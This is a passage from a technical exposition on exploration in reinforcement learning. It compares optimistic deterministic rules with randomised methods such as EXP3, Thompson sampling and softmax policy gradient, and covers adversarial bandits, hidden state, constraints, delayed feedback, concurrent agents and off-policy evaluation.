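Optimism's advantage is largest when success takes many correct actions in a row. An example is a chain of 20 states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent a step forward, and the other returns it to the start and ends the episode. The action that moves the agent forward differs from state to state. The only reward is at the far end.

An agent that picks uniformly at random succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million episodes. Epsilon-greedy does no better before its first success if its value estimates start at zero and it breaks ties at random, because it has no reward to learn from.

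An optimistic learner that remembers where each action led needs at most 21 episodes to reach the reward. It assumes that any untried action may lead to the reward, so it keeps heading for untried actions and never repeats one it knows is wrong. Each failed episode reveals a new wrong action, and there are only 20. This limit depends on deterministic outcomes. If a correct move sometimes failed by chance, the learner could not dismiss an action after one bad result and would need more episodes.

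A deterministic rule can still explore poorly. The last section described one that satisfies the Q-learning condition by cycling through the actions in each state. If it tries the wrong action first in every state, it passes the first state on every second episode and the second state on every fourth. It first completes the chain on episode 1,048,576, so it does about as badly as choosing actions at random.

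Thrun (1992) draws a more useful distinction for this problem, between undirected and directed exploration. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), undirected methods choose exploratory actions at random, without any knowledge specific to exploration, while directed methods use what the agent has observed to guide exploration. Technion's lecture notes *Efficient Exploration* add that undirected methods generally consider only the current state and often converge slowly. The cycling rule also considers only the current state, although it involves no chance.

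Whitehead (1991) proved a general version of the problem with random search. He considered tasks in which a Q-learning agent starts with all values at zero and gets a reward only on reaching a goal. Until then every update leaves the values at zero, so the agent acts at random. Let $P_+$ be the probability that a random action leads away from the goal, given that it changes the distance at all. If $P_+$ is above one half, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. At $P_+ = 0.55$, ten more steps of distance multiply the time by about seven. If $P_+$ is one half, the growth is linear. Whitehead expected values above one half to be common, since a robot that fits engine parts together at random will make far more useless moves than useful ones. He proposed that agents learn from a critic or by watching others.

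Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, found that a much smaller change was enough. Their Q-learning agent also starts with all values at zero but receives $-1$ for every action. Zero is now an optimistic estimate, because every route to the goal has a negative total reward. The agent is purely greedy and may break ties by any fixed rule. Taking an action lowers its value to $-1$ or below, so untried actions look better, and the longer the agent wanders among familiar states, the lower their values fall. In any environment with $n$ states, deterministic moves and a route from every state to every other, the agent reaches the goal in $O(n^3)$ steps. No algorithm that starts without knowledge of the environment has a better order of growth in the worst case.

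The two agents differ in what a value of zero means. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons proved that either penalising actions or changing the starting values makes exploration with uninformed Q-learning tractable, so its search time need not be exponential.

Memory can reduce the number of steps further. In one family of environments with 101 states, the greedy agent can need 62,475 steps, while a version that keeps a map and takes the shortest known route to its next untried action needs at most 3,974. But optimism does not always give the best plan. *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig, 1998) showed that always going to the nearest unvisited state does not minimise the worst-case time to reach a goal, although many had considered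 it a good way to explore.

### Looking for errors in the value estimates

Large problems have too many states for an agent to count visits to each. In their 2024 experiment, Griesbach and D'Eramo instead used the agent's own errors to identify where it still had something to learn. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, calculated with the agent's current estimates. The temporal-difference error, which is the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, estimates the Bellman error from a single step.

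Their system trains two neural networks. The exploitation network estimates ordinary action values $Q$. The exploration network estimates a second quantity, $E(s,a)$, which reflects the largest absolute error the agent can expect to meet after taking action $a$, with errors further ahead discounted. The designers chose the largest error because a sum would have rewarded the agent for prolonging an episode to collect many small ones. The exploration network also receives a summary of the exploitation network's current state, so that it can take account of errors that learning has already removed. During training the agent acts by

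$$\mu(s) = \arg\max_a \bigl[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s,a) + \lambda\,E(s,a)\bigr],$$

with $\lambda$ about 0.35 after tuning. This involves no random draw. The term for $Q$ keeps the agent near behaviour that earns reward, because the exploitation network learns poorly from data that are too far from its own policy.

The tests used three standard simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill with a reward only at the top, balancing a pole on a cart, and landing a spacecraft. The baseline was the same value-learning network with epsilon-greedy exploration, tuned separately. Across 50 runs per task, the deterministic explorer did better during training on all three, with the largest advantage on the landing task. Removing any one of the explorer's three main components worsened its results on that task.

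The agent still took uniformly random actions to fill its memory before the deterministic rule took over. In the tuned version, this lasted 2,829 steps. The comparison also covers only three small tasks and one simple form of random exploration. The researchers also replaced the landing task's random terrain with flat ground because unpredictable outcomes mislead the method, which they said could not yet cope with most stochastic environments.

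For example, once the parcel robot has learned that the ramp's average reward is 10, each trip still gives a reward of 12 or 2, so its prediction is off by 2 or 8, and by 3.2 on average. More data will not reduce this average error. A robot that seeks errors would still be drawn to the ramp when it had nothing left to learn there. UCB1's bonus, however, depends on visit counts and shrinks with every visit.

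A larger follow-up by Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, brought some randomness back. They extended the method to continuous actions, added it to TD3 and to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards policy entropy, and tested it on eight tasks, each with three kinds of reward. Results were comparable to the unmodified algorithms when the reward gave steady guidance and somewhat better when only reaching the goal was rewarded. The improvement was largest when every action was also penalized, so that an agent could avoid penalties by doing nothing. On one such task, swinging up a pendulum, none of the 20 runs of unmodified SAC reached the goal. On a hopping-robot task, the method did not help even when rewards were hard to find.

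In this version, one policy proposes an action that should earn reward, another proposes one that should reveal an error, and the agent picks between them at random, with odds that depend on their estimated advantages. The proposals themselves were deterministic with TD3 and random with SAC. The SAC version was more reliable, which the researchers took as a hint that random exploration may help even when an agent has a separate objective for exploring. The comparison is inconclusive because TD3 and SAC also differ in other ways.

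In Parker and Sheppard's Positive Error Bias, another 2025 method, the agent seeks only positive errors, where an outcome was better than expected. According to *Subjective functions* (2025), signed errors steer the agent away from places that turned out worse than expected, which an agent using absolute errors would seek out. Positive Error Bias chooses actions by softmax, so it too combines a directed signal with a random choice.

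### What optimism needs and noise does not

The main practical objection to deterministic exploration is that it needs a usable estimate of uncertainty. UCB1 gets one by counting how often it has tried each action. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so nearly all its counts would be zero, and it has to judge how far its experience in one situation applies to another.

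Linear models offer a way to do this. They describe each state and action by a list of $d$ known features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assume that the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The optimistic algorithm that Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analysed adds the bonus

$$\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(s,a)},$$

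where the matrix $\Sigma$ summarises the features of past actions and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. An action gets a large bonus if its features differ from those the agent has already tried. When every state and action has a feature of its own, the square root behaves roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in UCB1. With $H$ steps per episode and a smallest gap $\Delta_{\min}$ between the best action and any other, the leading term of the regret bound is of order $d^2H^3/\Delta_{\min}$, up to logarithmic factors.

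Zhang and his co-authors also proved that a broad class of algorithms with a lasting bonus of this kind cannot do better than that on some problems. Their lower bound on regret for all algorithms is smaller by a factor of about $d$, so some other method of exploring, deterministic or random, might have much lower regret when there are many features.

Deep neural networks learn their own features, and there is no comparably reliable formula for their uncertainty. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. *SOMBRL* (2025) learns a model of the environment, estimates the model's uncertainty with an ensemble or a similar method, and adds that uncertainty to the reward with a weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent is greedy, and at very large $\lambda$ it ignores the reward and only explores.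 The method is optimistic in the intended sense only if the uncertainty estimate is realistic. If all the networks in an ensemble agree on a wrong prediction, the added reward disappears and the agent can get stuck like a greedy one. If they disagree about things that don't affect the reward, the agent wastes time exploring those things. Optimism is also risky in a physical machine, because it sends the agent towards what it knows least about.

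Exploring with random noise saves computation because it needs no estimate of uncertainty. The 2025 method of Griesbach and D'Eramo roughly doubles the computation of the algorithm it extends, yet it gave no general advantage where the reward already guided the agent well. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) was motivated by the surprising success of such simple strategies in deep reinforcement learning. It derives bounds on how much experience Q-learning needs when it explores by a random walk, and these bounds depend on the structure of the problem. Where random steps soon reach every important state, a designer may have little reason to compute an uncertainty estimate, even though a deterministic rule would also work.

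## When is randomness provably necessary?

The regret bounds for rules such as UCB1 assume that rewards follow fixed probabilities, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it learns the result of each action before choosing the next. Without these assumptions, a deterministic rule can do worse than a random one, often for reasons that have little to do with discovering better actions. In some cases, no deterministic rule can do as well as the random one.

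### An opponent who can predict the choice

Suppose an adversary knows a deterministic agent's learning rule and sets the rewards of two arms. In each round, the adversary predicts which arm the agent will take, gives that arm a reward of 0 and gives the other arm 1. The agent then earns nothing over $T$ rounds. The two arms' rewards add up to $T$, so the better arm offers at least $T/2$, and the agent's regret is at least that large. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result.

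The adversary can simulate a deterministic agent beforehand and fix all the rewards, so it doesn't have to react during play. UCB1, for example, alternates between two arms as long as neither has given a reward. If the agent starts with A, and A gives a reward of 1 only in even rounds while B does so only in odd rounds, the agent chooses the wrong arm every time. A non-adversarial environment could cause the same failure if the timing of its rewards happened to line up with the agent's choices in this way.

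A deterministic learner can fail even if it sees the loss of every arm after each round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that, with $K$ arms, such a learner can incur a total loss of $T$ over $T$ rounds when the best arm would have incurred at most $T/K$. The learner has no need to explore, but it still does badly because the adversary can predict its next choice.

A fair coin removes the adversary's advantage. Whichever arm gets the 1, the agent takes it half the time, so it earns $T/2$ on average. But it would also earn only $T/2$ if B paid 1 in every round. The agent therefore has to learn from its results while staying unpredictable, and an algorithm called EXP3 does both. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe it in terms of losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. In each round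 the agent does the following:

1. It draws an arm from its current probabilities $p_i$, which start out equal.
2. It estimates the loss of the arm it took as $\ell_i/p_i$, and the loss of every other arm as 0.
3. It adds these estimates to a running total $\hat{L}_i$ for each arm, and makes the new probabilities proportional to $e^{-\eta \hat{L}_i}$.

Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the agent does not see an arm's loss. Suppose arm B has probability 0.2 and a loss of 0.5. The estimate is 2.5 if the agent takes B and 0 otherwise, which averages to $0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$, the true loss. Step 3 is a softmax over totals instead of averages, so even a small difference between two arms eventually dominates if it lasts.

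The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the agent reacts. Against an adversary that fixes its rewards in advance, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that

$$\text{expected regret after } T \text{ rounds} \;\leq\; \frac{\eta K T}{2} + \frac{\ln K}{\eta}.$$

The first term grows if the agent reacts too strongly to noisy estimates, and the second if it reacts too slowly. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$ makes them equal and gives a bound of $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 167, while a deterministic agent's regret can reach 5,000. No learner can guarantee regret of a lower order than $\sqrt{TK}$. When rewards follow fixed probabilities with a clear gap between the arms, UCB1's logarithmic regret is much lower in a long run, so an agent that guards against an adversary can have higher regret than necessary if there isn't one.

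EXP3's guarantee also requires the adversary to fix the losses before the agent draws its action, although the adversary may know the algorithm and all past choices (*Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, 2025). An adversary that knew the seed of the agent's pseudo-random numbers could predict every draw, so the agent would be as vulnerable as a deterministic one.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict loses every round. A player who shows each side with probability one half breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call such a probability distribution over moves a mixed strategy. In 1968, Baños studied how to play an unknown game repeatedly while seeing only one's own payoff. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, this problem is exactly equivalent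 to a bandit whose adversary reacts to past choices. In such games, both the learning rule and the finished policy may need randomness, since a player with nothing left to learn about matching pennies must still be unpredictable.

### Two states that look the same

An agent may also need randomness when it has no opponent but cannot see the whole state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a very small example, which can be pictured as a robot moving between two loading docks that look identical to its camera. The robot has to turn left at one dock and right at the other. The correct turn gives a reward of $+R$ and takes the robot to the other dock, while the wrong turn gives $-R$ and leaves it where it is.

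A deterministic policy based only on the camera image has to turn the same way at both docks. If the robot always turns left, it receives $+R$ at most once, then gets stuck at the other dock and receives $-R$ at every step, so its long-run average is $-R$. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, it is right half the time and averages 0. Since $R$ can be any size, the advantage of the coin has no upper limit.

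But the robot does better still if it remembers its last turn and makes the opposite one next. If its first turn is wrong, it loses $R$ once, and every later turn is correct, so its long-run average reward is $+R$. With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, always turning the same way has a discounted return of at most $-8$, the coin has an expected return of 0, and alternating returns at least 8. The coin only partly makes up for one missing bit of memory. A robot that knew the whole layout but could not remember its last turn would need the coin too, so the need for randomness here does not come from discovery.

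Navigation tasks have the same structure. In a maze discussed in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), four positions look alike, but the agent should go left in two of them and right in the other two. The best memoryless policy goes each way with probability close to one half, because a policy that always went the same way would never reach the goal from some starting points. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* mentions an agent looking for a printer, for which every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average. The best probabilities are not always even. In a task with three hidden states from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the best memoryless policy takes one of its two actions with probability about 0.39.

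*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that there is always an optimal memoryless policy whose randomness stays within a limit set by how many states the agent confuses, whatever the rewards are. An agent with enough memory can instead track the probability of each hidden state and treat those probabilities as its state. The problem is then fully observed, so the agent needs no randomness. However, Singh and his co-authors point out that this tracking can take a lot of computation and data, and usually rests on strong assumptions about the environment.

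Hidden state also weakens the separation between behaviour policy and target policy. With full observation, Q-learning finds the same values whichever policy gathers the data, provided that the policy tries every action in every state often enough. Singh and colleagues showed that with hidden state the values depend on the behaviour policy, which determines how often the agent is in each of the states it can't tell apart. If the dock robot gathers its data by tossing a coin, it spends equal time at both docks, and the estimates for left and right both converge to 0. A greedy policy then always turns the same way, which is the worst kind of policy available, and more random exploration would not correct this.

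### A budget that only a mixture can use up

In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent must maximise its reward while keeping another quantity within a limit. Suppose the parcel robot earns 9 by taking the lift, which uses 2 units of battery charge, or 6 by taking the corridor, which uses none, and its expected use per delivery may not exceed 1 unit. Always taking the lift breaks the limit, and always taking the corridor leaves the allowance unused. If the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin, it uses 1 unit and earns 7.5 on average, which is more than it can earn by always taking the corridor and still within the limit. The robot knows all these numbers from the start, so again the coin does not help it discover anything.

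Very little randomness is enough. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ limits on long-run average costs, an agent needs to randomise in at most $K$ states, at least when every deterministic policy leads to a single recurring set of states. For tasks that eventually end, *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result that one random draw can be enough. With $W$ constraints, the agent draws one of $W+1$ deterministic policies at the start and follows it throughout.

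Even this draw is unnecessary if the limit applies to an average over many deliveries, since the robot can alternate between the two routes and get the same 7.5. If the limit applies to the expected cost of a single delivery, only a random choice can reach 7.5. But that limit is weak, because half the time the robot spends 2 units, twice what the limit appears to allow. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers a stricter limit, which the expected future cost has to satisfy at every point the agent can reach, and proves that some deterministic policy is then optimal. The proof treats a random choice as a mixture of policies. Under the stricter limit, each policy in the mixture has to satisfy the limit by itself, so the agent can use the best of them.

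Random policies also make the computation easier. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that linear programming can efficiently find an optimal random policy under a limit on expected cost, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. McMahan still wants deterministic policies because random ones can behave badly, such as a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. The paper gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm handles several kinds of limit, but only one at a time.

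### Results that arrive late

Many systems act repeatedly before they receive any results. A news site, for example, may choose articles for thousands of readers before it updates its click counts. A deterministic rule that depends only on those counts will choose the same article for every one of those readers.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, spreads the choices out. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each arm. In each round it draws one value per arm and takes the arm with the highest draw, so it takes each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, given the data. In the two-armed example, suppose A's value is known to be 0.5, B's success probability has a uniform prior, and B has failed once. The probability that B is better is then $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If no further results arrive for 1,000 rounds, the agent takes B about 250 times,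 and the next update contains plenty of data on both arms. After five failures and no successes, the probability falls to $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%, so the agent rarely takes B, which is almost certainly worse.

Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, compared it with an upper-confidence-bound rule in a simulation of news recommendation. The agent chose among ten items, which occasionally retired and gave way to new ones, over a million rounds:

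| Results arrive every | Regret of the confidence-bound rule | Regret of Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 100 rounds | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 rounds | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

Chapelle and Li say the ratio grows because the deterministic confidence-bound rule repeats a bad choice until the next update. But delay explains only part of the difference, because Thompson sampling was already well ahead when every result arrived immediately. In a test on data from Yahoo's front page, the confidence-bound rule did well with a ten-minute delay but fell clearly behind with a one-hour delay.

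None of this proves that an agent must act randomly when its results arrive late. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) shows that confidence-bound rules keep their regret guarantees under delay, apart from an added penalty. In *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) found that this penalty can be as large as order $Kd$ for $K$ arms and a fixed delay of $d$ rounds, since the agent may spend up to $d$ rounds on one arm before it sees that it should switch. They reduced the penalty to order $d$ with successive elimination, which tries all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once the data show with high confidence that it is worse. To collect 20 results from each of ten arms with a delay of 1,000 rounds, successive elimination needs about 1,200 rounds, while the confidence-bound rule can need about 10,200.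 Successive elimination avoids the larger penalty without random draws, by dividing its trials among the arms while it waits.

An agent that faces both delayed results and an adversary needs to randomize. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, proved that a version of EXP3 has regret of order $\sqrt{(KT+D)\ln K}$, where $D$ is the total delay over all rounds. With two arms, delaying every result by ten rounds makes this expression about 2.4 times as large as it would be without delay.

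### Many copies of the same agent

Copies of a deterministic agent that share their data choose the same actions. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a task with ten parallel chains. Each agent picks a chain, cannot switch afterwards, and gets a reward only at the end. All the chains look equally good beforehand, but the agents are slightly more uncertain about some than about others. Agents that follow UCRL, an optimistic method, all choose the most uncertain chain until enough results have come back. It took 100,000 of them to match the average regret of 100 randomised agents.

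Some kinds of randomness can be worse than none. In a second task, the agents start in the middle of a chain of 100 positions. They know that one end has a large reward and the other a large penalty, but not which is which. If each agent draws a new guess before every step, as in the simplest parallel version of Thompson sampling, it keeps reversing direction and rarely reaches either end. The optimistic agents all walk the same way, and when the first one reaches the end, they all learn which end has the reward.

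Dimakopoulou and Van Roy solve this by drawing one random seed for each agent at the start. The agent combines its seed with the shared data to form its own plausible model of the task, and acts on that model. Different seeds lead the agents to explore different places, and because each seed stays fixed, an agent follows the same plan until new data change its model. On a third task, finding the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network, the optimistic agents had 50% more regret than the seeded ones, and the agents that made a new draw at every step had 191% more. A follow-up, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found the same advantage for seeds on a pole-balancing task as the number of agents grew.

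The agents need to differ from one another, but a designer can arrange this without randomness by giving each one a different seed from a fixed list. Randomness becomes necessary only if the agents are identical. Suppose two parcel robots with the same deterministic program meet in a narrow corridor and observe the same things. They always make the same choice, so they never get past each other. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to advance or back up, they make different choices half the time, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten attempts is about one in a thousand. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes the general version of this result, which goes back to Angluin in 1980. Identical deterministic computers in a ring cannot choose a leader. They can do so by tossing coins, although no fixed time limit is certain to be enough, or by comparing identity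 numbers if they have any.

### Records for judging a policy later

A company often wants to estimate how well a new policy would have done without deploying it. It can do this using records of the old policy's choices, a method called off-policy evaluation. Randomness in the old policy makes the estimate much easier to trust.

Suppose the parcel robot gets a signal at the bay that tells it whether the ramp is clear. The lift is then worth 10.8 if the ramp is clear and 1.8 if it is crowded. The robot takes the lift with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A typical record of 100 deliveries would look like this:

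| Ramp | Deliveries | Probability of lift | Lift trips | Value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 10.8 |
| Crowded | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 |

The owner wants to know what the robot would earn if it always took the lift. The plain average over the 42 lift trips is 10.4, which is too high because the robot mostly used the lift when the ramp was clear. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the probability of the choice that produced it, as EXP3 does with its losses. For a behaviour policy $\pi_0$ and a target policy $\pi$, the estimate from $n$ records is

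$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i|s_i)}\, r_i.$$

Here each lift trip gets a weight of 2 when the ramp is clear and 10 when it is crowded, and corridor trips get a weight of 0. The estimate is $(40 \times 2 \times 10.8 + 2 \times 10 \times 1.8)/100 = 9$, which is correct. The owner needs only the rewards and the probabilities, not a model of the building.

Now suppose the old policy was deterministic and took the lift only when the ramp was clear. The records contain no lift trips on a crowded ramp, so the formula would require dividing by zero. If the owner leaves those cases out, the estimate is 8.64, too low by exactly the missing $0.2 \times 1.8$. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when rewards cannot be negative, the method always underestimates by the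 value the new policy would get from choices the old one never made. More records do not reduce the error. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes the same problem in advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins and the records contain no results for the losing advertisements.

Unlike the coin in the dock example, randomness here provides missing information, though to whoever evaluates the policy later and not necessarily to the agent. A fixed schedule, such as taking the lift on every second delivery, could provide it too. But if the ramp tended to be crowded on just those deliveries, the estimate would be wrong, and the owner might never notice. A random draw rules out such a coincidence on average, and the owner can use its known probabilities to weight each result.

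Tanaka and his co-authors note that large commercial systems often use deterministic policies because random choices among so many items are inefficient and risky. Their method instead uses the randomness in users' clicks, since users may click on different items even when a site always shows the same ranked list. It weights each result by the probability of a click on that item under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The estimates are correct on average if every item that users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, and if an item's value after a click does not depend on the rest of the list. In practice the click probabilities must be estimated, and errors in their ratios carry over into the result.

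The amount and placement of the randomness also matter. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) simulates a new policy that chooses evenly among the ten best of 10,000 actions. When the old policy chose evenly among all 10,000, only one record in a thousand involved those ten, and each of these records got a weight of 1,000. The resulting estimates were often close to zero or far too high. The alternative was an old policy that randomised only among the ten actions ranked highest by a rough earlier estimate, which puts far more of the records on actions the new policy would choose.

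## Why do policy-gradient methods add noise even when the policy is deterministic?

Records of random choices can show how a different policy would have done. Policy-gradient methods apply this idea during learning, using the agent's own random choices to estimate how a slightly different policy would do. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and $J(\theta)$ is the total reward to expect with those parameters. The agent estimates the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, which gives the effect on $J$ of a small change in each parameter, and takes a step uphill:

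$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\widehat{\nabla_\theta J}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The agent has no formula for $J$ because it does not know how the environment turns actions into rewards. It therefore needs to vary its actions to find out which direction increases $J$, even if no action far from its current one is better.

### A gradient from sampled actions

In a bandit, $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a)$, where $r(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since the derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$,

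$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\bigr].$$

The last expression is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the agent can estimate it by drawing an action, observing its reward and multiplying the reward by the score, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$. This estimate is correct on average and requires no model of the environment. In a Markov decision process, the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ replaces $r(a)$, and the average also covers the states the policy visits.

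Suppose the agent keeps a preference number for each arm of the two-armed example and turns the preferences into probabilities by softmax. Let $p$ be the probability of B, the better arm. The score for B's preference $\theta_B$ is $1-p$ when the agent takes B and $-p$ when it takes A, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_B} = p(1-p)\,r_B - (1-p)\,p\,r_A = p(1-p)\,(r_B - r_A).$$

With average rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, the gradient is 0.075 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.003 at $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0$ it is zero, even though B's average reward is still 0.3 higher. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that every deterministic policy has a zero gradient here, whether it takes the best arm or the worst. An algorithm that is only guaranteed to reach a point of zero gradient may therefore end up with any arm.

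A small $p$ also makes recovery slow. If every update equalled its average and the learning rate were 0.1, the agent would need about 1,800 rounds to raise $p$ from 1% to 50%, and about 17,000 to raise it from 0.1% to 50%.

### Softmax sampling without an exploration bonus

Mei and his co-authors proved that, with a small enough constant learning rate, the agent converges to the best arm with probability 1. Unlike the greedy agent, it then does not abandon B for good after some bad luck, even though the gradient fades as B becomes rare. The agent only draws from its softmax probabilities and updates them, with no bonus for uncertainty and no extra random trials.

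The factor that slows recovery also keeps the agent from committing permanently to one arm. When the agent takes an arm of probability $\pi(a)$ and receives reward $R$, it changes that arm's preference by $\eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,R$, which shrinks as $\pi(a)$ approaches 1. Mei and colleagues show that this keeps the other arms' probabilities from falling faster than in proportion to $1/t$. The agent therefore keeps returning to every arm, as it does under epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$.

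*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate, however large, as long as no two arms have the same average reward. The central step shows by contradiction that the agent takes at least two arms infinitely often. If it eventually took only one arm forever, the probabilities of the other arms would have a finite sum over all rounds. That sum would limit how far any preference could move, so every arm's probability would stay above some positive minimum. The agent would then take every arm infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. A further argument shows that the best arm is among those taken infinitely often and that its probability approaches one.

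This guarantee sets no limit on how long convergence takes. In a simulation with four arms, *Small steps no more* reports ten runs of a million rounds at each of four learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, every run soon converged. After a million rounds, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still far from the best arm, as were three of the ten at 1,000. In these runs, the policy gave an inferior arm a probability close to 1. Softmax sampling alone does not guarantee eventual convergence to the best arm. With some faster variants of the update, the policy concentrates on one arm so quickly that the agent has a positive probability of drawing the same inferior arm forever.

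Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, measured what this costs in regret, using a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best arm and the next best. If the learning rate is at most of order $\Delta^2/\log n$ over $n$ rounds with $k$ arms, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{k \log k\,\log n}{\eta}.$$

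With larger learning rates, the regret can be linear. Lattimore constructed a problem with two nearly equal good arms and many much worse ones. While the agent is learning to avoid the bad arms, its preferences for both good arms rise, but one rises faster by chance. By the time the bad arms are negligible, the agent gives nearly all its probability to one good arm, possibly the worse one, and may keep favoring it for the rest of a very long run. This is consistent with eventual convergence, which may come after the $n$ rounds have ended.

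*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), also by Lattimore, extends the upper bound to the ordinary algorithm with separate rounds. Even at the largest learning rate that the first analysis covers, the bound grows like $\log^2 n/\Delta^2$, while the bound for UCB1, a deterministic rule, grows like $\log n/\Delta$. Choosing that learning rate also requires knowing $\Delta$, which UCB1 does not need. The main advantage of softmax sampling is that it works with large neural networks, for which a reliable uncertainty bonus is hard to compute. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves convergence at any constant learning rate when preferences are weighted sums of features instead of separate values for each arm, provided the features meet certain conditions.

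The agent's randomness fades as it learns because nothing in $J$ rewards it. A designer can reward it by adding the policy's entropy to the objective. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a policy by the expected best result of several tries, given the agent's uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, there is a 0.75 probability that arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and arm 0 gives 0. Otherwise, the rewards are swapped. With one try, the best policy always takes arm 1 and gets an average reward of 0.75. With two independent tries from the same policy, the best policy takes arm 1 with probability 0.75, and the better try gets an average reward of 0.81. On a set of simplified Atari games, an algorithm based on this objective did better than the standard policy-gradient method PPO with an entropy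 bonus.

But randomness is optimal in that example only because both tries must use the same fixed policy. A deterministic rule that takes arm 1 first and arm 0 second always gets the reward of 1.

### Small noise makes a poor measurement

With Gaussian action noise, $a = \mu + \sigma\xi$, the score with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2 = \xi/\sigma$, and a single trial with reward $R$ gives the estimate

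$$\widehat{\frac{dJ}{d\mu}} = \frac{R\,\xi}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the parcel robot's reward at speed $v$ is $10 - 4(v-1.5)^2$ and its policy gives a speed of 1 metre per second. At that speed the reward is 9 and its slope is 4. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope estimate averages 4, but the estimate from a single trip has a standard deviation of about 90, because the robot multiplies the whole reward of about 9 by $\xi/0.1$. The robot needs about 8,000 trips to reduce the standard error to 1. With $\sigma = 0.01$ it needs about 800,000, because the variance grows as $1/\sigma^2$.

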